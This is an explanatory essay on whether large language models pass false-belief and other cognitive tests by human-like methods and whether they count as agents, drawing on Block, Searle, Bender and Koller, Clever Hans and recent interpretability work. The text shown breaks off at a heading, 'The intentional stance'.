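# Whether language models solve social and cognitive tasks differently from humans, and whether they can still be called agents

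## The tasks, the terms and the kinds of evidence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models now pass many of the tests that psychologists use to study how people understand one another, reason and plan. Researchers disagree about whether passing shows that the models have the abilities the tests are meant to detect, because a program and a person can arrive at the same answer in different ways. They also disagree about whether anything that works this way can count as an agent, meaning something that acts rather than merely producing output.

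One of the tests is a short story about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes away. While he is out, someone moves it to a green cupboard. Participants have to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because he does not know the chocolate was moved. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced stories of this kind in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that another person can believe something false (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Psychologists call this a false-belief task. It tests theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Theory of mind is one of the socio-cognitive abilities people use in dealing with others, which also include coordinating with them and keeping commitments.

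When a model answers "the blue cupboard", we can ask whether a person would give the same answer and whether the model reached it the way a person does. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, put these two questions in symbols. A person observes someone's action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by a computation *f*. The model takes in the same *A* and arrives at *M′* by a computation *f′*. The question about behaviour is whether *M* = *M′*, and the question about method is whether *f* = *f′*.

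Matching human behaviour on a task does not show that a language model uses the same method. Hu and her co-authors illustrate this with the mirror test, which a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself or that children pass in the same way. On their reading of the literature, most claims that language models have theory of mind rest on answers that match those of humans, while most denials rest on signs that the computation differs, and both can be true of the same model.

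Psychologists have not settled how people understand other minds, so saying that a model solves a social task "as a person does" does not yet specify a process. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes three views among psychologists: people apply a folk theory of how minds work, they imagine themselves in the other person's place, or they do both.

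### How a language model produces an answer

The program first cuts its input into tokens, strings of characters that may be whole words or fragments. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention blends information from the surrounding text into every token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, "be" might receive the highest probability after "To be or not to". The program selects a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

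The layers follow rules that an algorithm learns, rather than rules that developers write. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, until the network predicts the next token well across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction. To get an assistant, developers train the base model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this further training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model.

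The objective a language model is trained on does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that because language models learn to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all they do. The argument also leaves out the further training that models receive after this stage.

Developers train some assistants, known as reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This chain of thought lets a model solve problems it could not solve in a single pass through its layers, but it is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical steps can even improve results. A chain of thought that mentions what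 Maxi believes is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation involved anything like Maxi's belief.

An agent system puts a model inside other software, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness composes the prompt, treats some of the model's outputs as commands to tools such as a search engine, feeds the results back in, stores notes, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Lin observes that this loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

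A claim that is true of one of these three things may be false of another. A base model can fail a false-belief test because it does not reply in the required format, even though it assigns the higher probability to the correct continuation. A bare model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, but a system can carry information over if its harness logs and retrieves past conversations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, but played reasonably once they had explicit steps for reasoning and verification. This leaves open whether the network gained an ability or only the system around it did. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if the owner reliably consults it. If they are right about people, an agent system can have an ability that the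 network at its centre lacks.

### Ability and method

Cognitive scientists separate competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, how it does on a particular test under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in linguistics in 1965. A test can underestimate or overestimate competence. A child may know what Maxi believes but answer wrongly because the wording of the question confused her. A model may answer correctly because the story and its solution were in the training data, or because some surface feature of the text correlates with the right answer. Comparisons between humans and models are also often uneven, because experimenters give human participants instructions, practice trials and attention checks but give the model only a bare prompt.

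People can credit a model with too much because of a score, but they can also credit it with too little. Van Duijn and colleagues, using a term from Millière and Rathkopf, call the second tendency anthropocentric bias, which means dismissing a capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Much of the debate is about whether that is always a mistake.

To define "in a human way", researchers usually start from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level is what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementational level is the material that carries them out. The teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises the example of a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, its algorithmic level is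 the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9, and its implementational level is the wires and transistors.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps. For example, one program might compute 47 + 38 by adding 7 and 8, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding 4, 3 and 1 to reach 85. Another might look up the answer in a long table of sums. These programs would be only weakly equivalent, even if they ran on the same chip. A shopkeeper adding with a pencil would be strongly equivalent to a cash register that followed the same carrying steps. A system's method, in this sense, is its sequence of internal steps, whatever the system is made of.

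Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that Pylyshyn required the same functional architecture, meaning the same stock of basic operations, as well as the same steps. Suppose the shopkeeper knows by heart that 7 + 8 is 15, while his daughter counts it out on her fingers, and both then carry the 1. Whether they use the same method depends on whether the finger-counting is one of the steps or just her way of performing a step. Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for any comparison of language models with brains. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong" for a looser match on seven features of process, such as trial and revision. Whatever one thinks of the new labels, "the same method" means little until someone says how finely to divide the steps.

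Language models fit awkwardly into Marr's scheme. Engineers understand the hardware, wrote the software that multiplies the matrices, and chose the training objective, but for most tasks they still cannot say what procedure a trained network uses. Keller and Eisenmann identify this as the familiar black-box problem of machine learning. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so a good explanation of a network may have to draw on both levels.

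### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from giving a system the test and scoring its answers. Researchers can collect it from any system, including commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and compare the scores directly with those of humans. But a correct answer about Maxi can come from tracking his belief, from memory of the published story, or from a surface cue. Experimenters alter the story to narrow down these explanations. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where the chocolate is. A model that still answers "blue" may be following a familiar pattern, or it may have failed to work out that transparent doors let Maxi see in.

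Changing a test can provide evidence that a model and people solve it differently, even when their answers match closely. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts human choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that Centaur does not use the meaning of the instructions, and they consider it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

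Finer measurements of behaviour, such as response times, can vary with the method a person uses. Someone who counts on her fingers needs longer for 7 + 8 than for 7 + 2, and someone who recalls the sum may not. But *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports cannot decide between rival computational models of human thought unless the states in those models correspond, type by type, to states of the brain. If that is correct, psychologists cannot establish even the human half of *f* = *f′* without neuroscience.

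In decoding, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes a text, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. Millière and Buckner explain the technique with grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb has to agree with "keys", not "cabinet". If a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information. For the Maxi story, the probe would have to predict where he thinks the chocolate is separately from where it is. However, a powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself, in which case its success is weak evidence about the model. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use to produce its output.

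Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information it encodes. Researchers change its internal activity and observe whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. For instance, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations makes it worse at matching verbs to subjects. With Maxi, an experimenter would change the encoding of his belief from the blue cupboard to the green one and check whether the model predicts that he will look in the green one. The technique can also trace errors. When a model wrongly writes a plural verb, the experimenter can check whether the activations encode "plural", set them to "singular", and see whether the model then writes a singular verb.

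Such an experiment supports the claim that a model uses a piece of information, but it does not show that the model follows the same steps as a person. For that, researchers have to map the network's internal states onto the variables of a proposed procedure, and show that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable would. Millière and Buckner report that the fit is typically approximate, and that some networks appear to combine many separate rules of thumb instead of using a single procedure. Researchers would also need to know the procedure people use, to compare the two.

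Causal evidence is the strongest of the three kinds and also the scarcest. It requires access to a model's weights, so most researchers study small models on narrow tasks. Developers can examine their own frontier models, but others cannot easily check the results. There is almost no causal evidence for agent systems. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the evidence on five topics, including theory of mind and self-knowledge, and listed no causal studies of agent systems in interaction for any of them. These systems are probably also harder to study because their next action depends on the network, the prompt, stored notes and the replies of tools, over many calls to the model. An experimenter who edits the activations in one call must follow the effect through all the rest. Claims about what agent systems know or intend therefore rest on behaviour, or on experiments with the network alone,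 whose results may not apply to the whole system.

### Two senses of "agent"

The standard philosophical account of action goes back to Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). It holds that a person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief of hers rationalise her action, by showing what she saw in favour of it, and also cause it. Suppose Maxi wants his chocolate and believes that it is in the blue cupboard. This desire and belief make sense of his walking to the cupboard, and they also cause him to do it. Davidson insisted on causation because someone can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Maxi might want the chocolate but go to the kitchen only because his mother called him. Intentional agency is acting because of one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.

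On Davidson's account, a language model is an agent only if it has beliefs and desires and these produce its outputs. An agent system that searches for flights and books a seat behaves as though it wanted the seat, but this behavior does not settle whether anything inside the system amounts to the desire that the account requires.

Computer scientists require less of an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues use a definition in which agents perform actions, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their policy, the rule that links situations to actions. This definition doesn't require beliefs or desires, so a program that learns a video game by trial and error meets it. Companies that advertise an "AI agent" use the word in roughly this sense, which doesn't imply agency in Davidson's sense. Lin similarly distinguishes task competence from agency, and warns against treating fluent style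 as evidence of beliefs or desires. Some philosophers have also proposed conditions for minimal agency that are weaker than those for adult humans, to cover infants, animals and some machines.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what a difference in method implies. Some researchers hold that an ability such as theory of mind consists partly in how it works, so a model that uses the wrong method lacks the ability however well it scores. Others reply that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so a model may have it even if it works differently from a human. Some philosophers grant that language models fall short of full intentional agency but argue that some models have a lesser or different kind. Others deny that language models are agents at all. They argue that a model has no goals or norms of its own because it does not produce and maintain itself as a living thing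 does.

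## The case that the wrong method rules out the ability

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that understanding a story partly consists in going through the right kind of process. On their view, good answers are evidence of understanding only while we have reason to think that such a process produced them. If we learn that the answers were produced in some other way, getting more of them doesn't add evidence. They think certain machines are like a pupil who gets full marks by copying every answer from her neighbour, whose teacher can't use those marks to judge whether she can add.

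### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued for this view by attacking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine might pass because the judge is gullible. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

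Block therefore began by revising the test to make it easier to defend. His version has no judge, and it defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. This definition avoids an objection that defeats similar definitions of pain. An actor can groan convincingly without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep up a perfect pretence of intelligence without being intelligent.

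Block then described a machine that could. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a very large team of programmers with a very long time could list every string in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

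This machine has a sensible reply to whatever the person types, so it is intelligent by the repaired definition. But it only searches a list. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. If so, the ability to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view Block calls psychologism.

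Block uses the case of Jones to answer the objection that he has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. People who find this out stop taking his games as a sign of genius, and they don't need a new concept to do so.

Block argues in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it repeats what people once thought of. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into being by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. His argument makes a language model's intelligence depend on what the model does with its training text, so it doesn't support the common complaint that a model can't be intelligent because that text came from people.

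### The size of the table

The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them. The machine then needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings.

A much smaller machine has the same problem. Suppose the conversation uses only Basic English, a reduced vocabulary of 850 words, and every remark is exactly five words long. The person then has 850⁵ possible remarks, about 4.4 × 10¹⁴, most of them gibberish. Storing one reply to each, at ten bits per word, takes about 2.8 petabytes, which a data centre could hold. But a sensible reply to the second remark depends on the first, so the second exchange needs (850⁵)² replies, about 2 × 10²⁹. The third needs 8.7 × 10⁴³ and the sixth 7.6 × 10⁸⁷, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In general,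 with a vocabulary of *V* words and remarks of *L* words, exchange number *k* needs *V* raised to the power *L* × *k* replies.

Block replies that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, that implication would refute the definition. In the same way, a single conceivable machine that talks well without being intelligent refutes the definition of intelligence as a capacity to talk well.

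A lookup table big enough for an hour of conversation could never be built, so any real machine that converses for an hour must produce its replies in a way that needs less storage. One can therefore accept Block's argument and still treat a long, sensible conversation as good evidence of intelligence. Block was less sure, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. He thought a machine with a few stored conversation trees and ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most of them.

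### Two arguments about meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to some researchers' claim that programs like Roger Schank's, which answered questions about stories, literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, the program could answer that he did not, even though that isn't stated in the story.

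Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by shape. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are stories and questions, and he uses the rules to choose symbols to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks, and that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics".

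Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand something the person doesn't, which is the point in dispute.

The critics can argue that the system understands by appealing to conceptual-role semantics, on which a symbol gets its meaning from its role in a network of inferences. Block (1986) advocated a version of this view in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. For the system to answer the question about the hamburger, its rules must connect the symbol for "hamburger" with those for "burned", "eat" and "pay" roughly as Chinese speakers do. If these connections make up meaning, the symbols have meaning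 even though the man shuffling them doesn't know it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply this idea to language models. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful without a clear referent in the world, and that text is full of evidence about how concepts relate.

Millière and Buckner identify a serious gap in this reply. Block's theory required the network of roles to run from sensory input to behaviour, and a model that handles only text has neither in any straightforward sense. A robot with a camera would come closer, though Searle thinks the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

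In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that someone can use *e* to communicate. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn how expressions relate to intentions.

Their illustration is an octopus, O, who taps an underwater cable between two islands. Two stranded English speakers, A and B, use the cable to send each other messages. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar-looking messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how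 to make a weapon out of sticks. O cannot help, because he has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with anything in the world.

Another group of philosophers replies that a speaker's words can refer to something she knows almost nothing about. Someone who has only heard that Archimedes was a Greek can still ask when Archimedes died, and her question is about Archimedes. According to Saul Kripke, her use of the name is connected to him through a chain of speakers, who each learned it from the one before. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer in the same way, provided that the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Steffen Koch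 argues that a model's design, which makes it continue past usage, takes the place of this intention. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement.

If the argument from inherited reference succeeds, it shows that a model's sentences have meaning, but Bender and Koller were also asking for understanding, which takes more. O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if O still couldn't help A.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they described the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner report that current models converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument as stated, which concerned systems trained only on string prediction. But assistants aren't trained on that alone,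 so the argument no longer applies directly to the systems most people use.

The two arguments rest on different objections from Block's. Searle says explicitly that his point is not that machines can match in input and output while working on different principles. If he is right, a model that followed the human steps exactly would still understand nothing, because understanding depends on causal powers like those of the brain, and no program provides them. Block, by contrast, thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Bender and Koller object to what O had to learn from and leave his internal steps open. They also expect the deficit to show up in behaviour eventually, whereas the behaviour of Block's machine never reveals one. Evidence about a model's internal steps is therefore relevant to Block's argument but can't answer Searle's, and richer training data is relevant only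 to Bender and Koller's.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues summed up the complaint about training by calling language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a language model strings words together by their statistics, with no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that nobody has shown, just by describing the training, that it fails to produce a model of the world or of the reader's mind. A network might come to represent readers' states of mind because this helps it predict text, or because developers reward replies that people prefer. They concede that training sometimes does explain a model's words without the mental state those words suggest. A model that has read many descriptions of pain, for example, could produce such descriptions without feeling any.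 But completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task as well as a prediction task.

### A second route to the right answer

A more cautious version of the view is that passing a psychological test may mean something else when the test-taker is not a person, because psychologists designed their tests for people and validated them on people. This version requires no claim about what intelligence is.

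Passing a test is weaker evidence of an ability when the test can also be passed without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 90 per cent of children who understand false beliefs pass a certain test, and 10 per cent of those who don't understand them also pass. If a child has a 50 per cent chance of having the ability before the test, a pass raises that to 90 per cent. Now suppose that a model with the ability would also pass 90 per cent of the time, but a model without it would pass 80 per cent of the time, because its training text contains hundreds of similar stories with their solutions. A pass then raises the probability from 50 to only 53 per cent.

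Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. Hans also answered strangers correctly, so simple fraud was not the explanation. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see him. Questioners tensed slightly as the tapping began and relaxed when it reached the right number. Hans stopped when they relaxed, so his skill was in reading posture, not arithmetic.

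Bender and Koller describe similar findings about BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. Tomer Ullman tested theory of mind in a similar way, by altering false-belief stories. A model may also succeed partly because the correct answer happens to be a probable string of words.

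A failure on an altered question needs to be interpreted as carefully as a success on the original. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. They compare this with people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although most of them know that it was Noah. These people answered by association but could have done otherwise, and the same may be true of the models.

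For decades, researchers studying animal minds have faced the problem that a second route can lead to the same success. In experiments published in 2000 by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, low-ranking chimpanzees competing with dominant ones tended to go for food that the dominant animal could not see. The low-ranking chimpanzees seemed to understand what others see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that a chimpanzee could do as well with a rule about behaviour, such as "a dominant animal goes for food that it has been facing". Nearly any success will fit both accounts, because an animal that understands other minds must infer what is in them from the same visible cues as an animal that only follows rules about behaviour.

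One proposed solution relies on the animal's own experience. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, one of them opaque, and then watches someone else put them on. It has never seen how others behave in these goggles, so it has no rule about them to follow and can work out who is unable to see only from its own experience. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues ran a related test in 2019 with barriers instead of goggles. Apes that had found a barrier to be opaque tended to look where a person behind it would mistakenly search, while apes that had found it to be see-through did not. A sceptic can still devise a behavioural rule that fits the results, but such rules become more and more contrived.

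This solution is harder to use with language models because, unlike chimpanzees, they may well have been trained on descriptions of the goggles experiment. Experimenters have to keep inventing new tests and decide how new each one must be. Changing Maxi's name is plainly not enough. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that there is no agreed threshold, and that people's scores also depend on practice and wording.

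### Which methods disqualify?

A trained network does more than look up stored answers. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. More careful sceptics say that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on those that don't. This is a claim about degree, and it leaves open how different a problem must be from the training examples before solving it counts as understanding.

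Block says little about what kind of processing intelligence requires. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, adds that this may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits he wishes he could say more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to him that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies so long as the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that Dennett had already conceded his main point by setting a condition on the processing. He also thought the condition was a bad one. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since human thinking may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some version of the lookup machine may pass.

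Simplicity can't be the only fault either. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He is inclined to deny that it thinks, even though it is very complex, and he doubts that unintelligent machines of this sort share any interesting kind of processing. He admits that his argument here is incomplete, and many people would not share his verdict. The lookup machine clearly lacks intelligence, but intuitions are much less reliable for machines that are less like it.

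Block accepts that a being could be intelligent without thinking the way humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence for that reason. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the same mistake about language models mechanistic chauvinism. Block's argument only requires that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence. But in a footnote he says that one symbol-manipulating robot has no thoughts because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. If that reason applied generally, it could exclude the Martians too.

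The Clever Hans case suggests that a method is wrong if it doesn't depend on the fact that makes the answer right. The answer to a sum depends on the numbers, but Hans's tapping depended on his questioner's posture. Similarly, "the blue cupboard" is right because of what Maxi has and hasn't seen. If a model's answer stays the same when what Maxi has seen changes, and follows some other feature of the story instead, its method is wrong. A method that no human uses could still meet this criterion.

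Block's machine could do this too, because it has a suitable entry for every version of the story. To exclude it, we have to require that the same working parts serve for many stories, so that whatever registers Maxi's ignorance about the chocolate would also register someone else's ignorance about a letter or a fire. This requirement is close to Dennett's proposal, but systems can meet it to a greater or lesser extent, and researchers can investigate how far a given network reuses its parts.

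A stricter view is that theory of mind is whatever process people use. Those who hold it have to decide which features of that process are essential, and there is no agreed list. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of belief. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe, and some theories treat this discomfort as part of believing. On those theories, a system that calmly revised its opinions would have no beliefs.

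## The case that a different method can yield the same ability

A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both add, though the calculator works in binary and the child in base ten. Philosophers who think that language models could have some human abilities start from cases like this. They can agree with Block that a machine that only searches a list of stored replies has no intelligence, but they object to concluding that a model doesn't really solve a problem just because it solves it in its own way.

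### Multiple realisation and the problem of grain

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be the same thing as a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours. He proposed that a state counts as pain because injury causes it and it makes the animal withdraw and protect itself. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. Economists can state laws about money even though coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common, and Fodor thought psychological laws could likewise hold across very different kinds of brain. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same mental ability.

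Scientists who study animal minds often assume something similar. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls this assumption the cognition thesis. The thesis is that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers first looked for cognition in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds. Anyone who wants to add computers to the list still has to specify which arrangement produces cognition.

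The standard objection is that whether two systems share an ability depends on how coarsely we describe it. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had described mental states coarsely but brains in fine detail. Human and octopus hunger look like the same state only if we ignore how differently people and octopuses get food. Similarly, if the ability in Maxi's case is predicting where he will look, a model that reliably gives the right answer has it. But if the prediction has to be made by imagining oneself in his place, most other methods fail by definition. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem, and point out that on a very coarse account of belief, even a chess computer has beliefs.

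Putnam's argument for multiple realisation keeps the organisation of a mind fixed and varies the material. His argument would cover a silicon copy of a human brain in which a chip does the job of each neuron. But a language model probably differs from a person in the steps it takes as well as in its material, so anyone who credits it with a human ability also needs an argument that the steps can differ.

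### Failures that don't show a lack of ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make such an argument in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, but they begin with failures. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions. They complain that when a model does well, researchers ask whether it succeeded for the wrong reasons, but when it does badly, researchers often assume it lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability, and they find three other causes of failure in language models.

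A test may demand a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Answering questions about grammar, for example, is a separate skill from being sensitive to it. An experimenter can test a model's sensitivity by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking for the number of the better sentence, or by measuring the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods and found that models often did better when probabilities were measured.

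A demand that people hardly notice can be hard for a model to meet. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". They compare the failure to a problem with eyesight, because the network never receives the individual letters.

A model may also have too little computation available when it answers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test item, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and the model has to say what was too big if the person needs larger jars. With the same question and the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

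Finally, one mechanism in the network may interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples, so it got all of those right but did badly on other sums. It then formed a general procedure for adding, but its scores on other sums stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the procedure.

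A model's defenders could use these three causes to excuse any failure. To tell excuses from explanations, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the network that produce the model's successes. If it comes from other parts, it is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. This is a good test, but it requires access to the network's internals and some idea of how they work. Without that, researchers can argue indefinitely about whether a task demand is extra or part of the ability being tested, as they have over the counting in some letter-string puzzles.

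Interference also raises a doubt about the definition of competence. Suppose the memorised answers had remained and always overridden the general procedure. The network would be able to add, but only under ideal conditions that never occur. We might prefer to say only that it contained a part that could add.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of treating any substantial difference in strategy as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model does as well as the average person or better. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's computations are, however little they resemble ours. A model with a general procedure for addition could add, even if no person had ever used that procedure, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums couldn't, because it would have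 no answer for a sum outside the table.

Nanda and colleagues' network, which was trained to do clock arithmetic, is a real example. It treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining rotations around a circle, using identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Children don't learn to add this way, but the method gives correct answers to sums that weren't in the training data. It would be odd to say the network can't do clock arithmetic just because it uses trigonometry.

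Millière and Rathkopf therefore think that method matters. They agree with Block that some methods disqualify a system, and they explain what is wrong with those methods, which Block found hard to do. A model can still fail their standard, because a method that differs from ours may not be general.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities can guide the study of language models without setting conditions that every thinker must meet. They are answering the objection that human thought is the only proper yardstick, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language and models learn from text people wrote. They agree that we have to begin with human abilities, because we know of no others to look for. But they treat these abilities as what Alexandria Boyle calls "investigative kinds", which researchers use to decide where to start searching. As researchers learn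 how models work, they may revise their list of abilities, and may end up with categories that fit models better than people.

They add that we should use experiments to determine whether a model has an ability. If we defined an ability as requiring biological material, no silicon system could have it, whatever the experiments showed. They conclude that we should compare algorithms and set material aside.

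This second point doesn't count against the view that theory of mind consists in following the human algorithm. On that view too, experiments can test whether a model has the ability, and a silicon system could pass. To answer it, Millière and Rathkopf have to rely on their claim that human abilities are only a starting point. A defender of the view can reply that if researchers keep revising what "theory of mind" means to fit what they find in models, they may stop talking about the ability that children acquire.

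### The intentional stance

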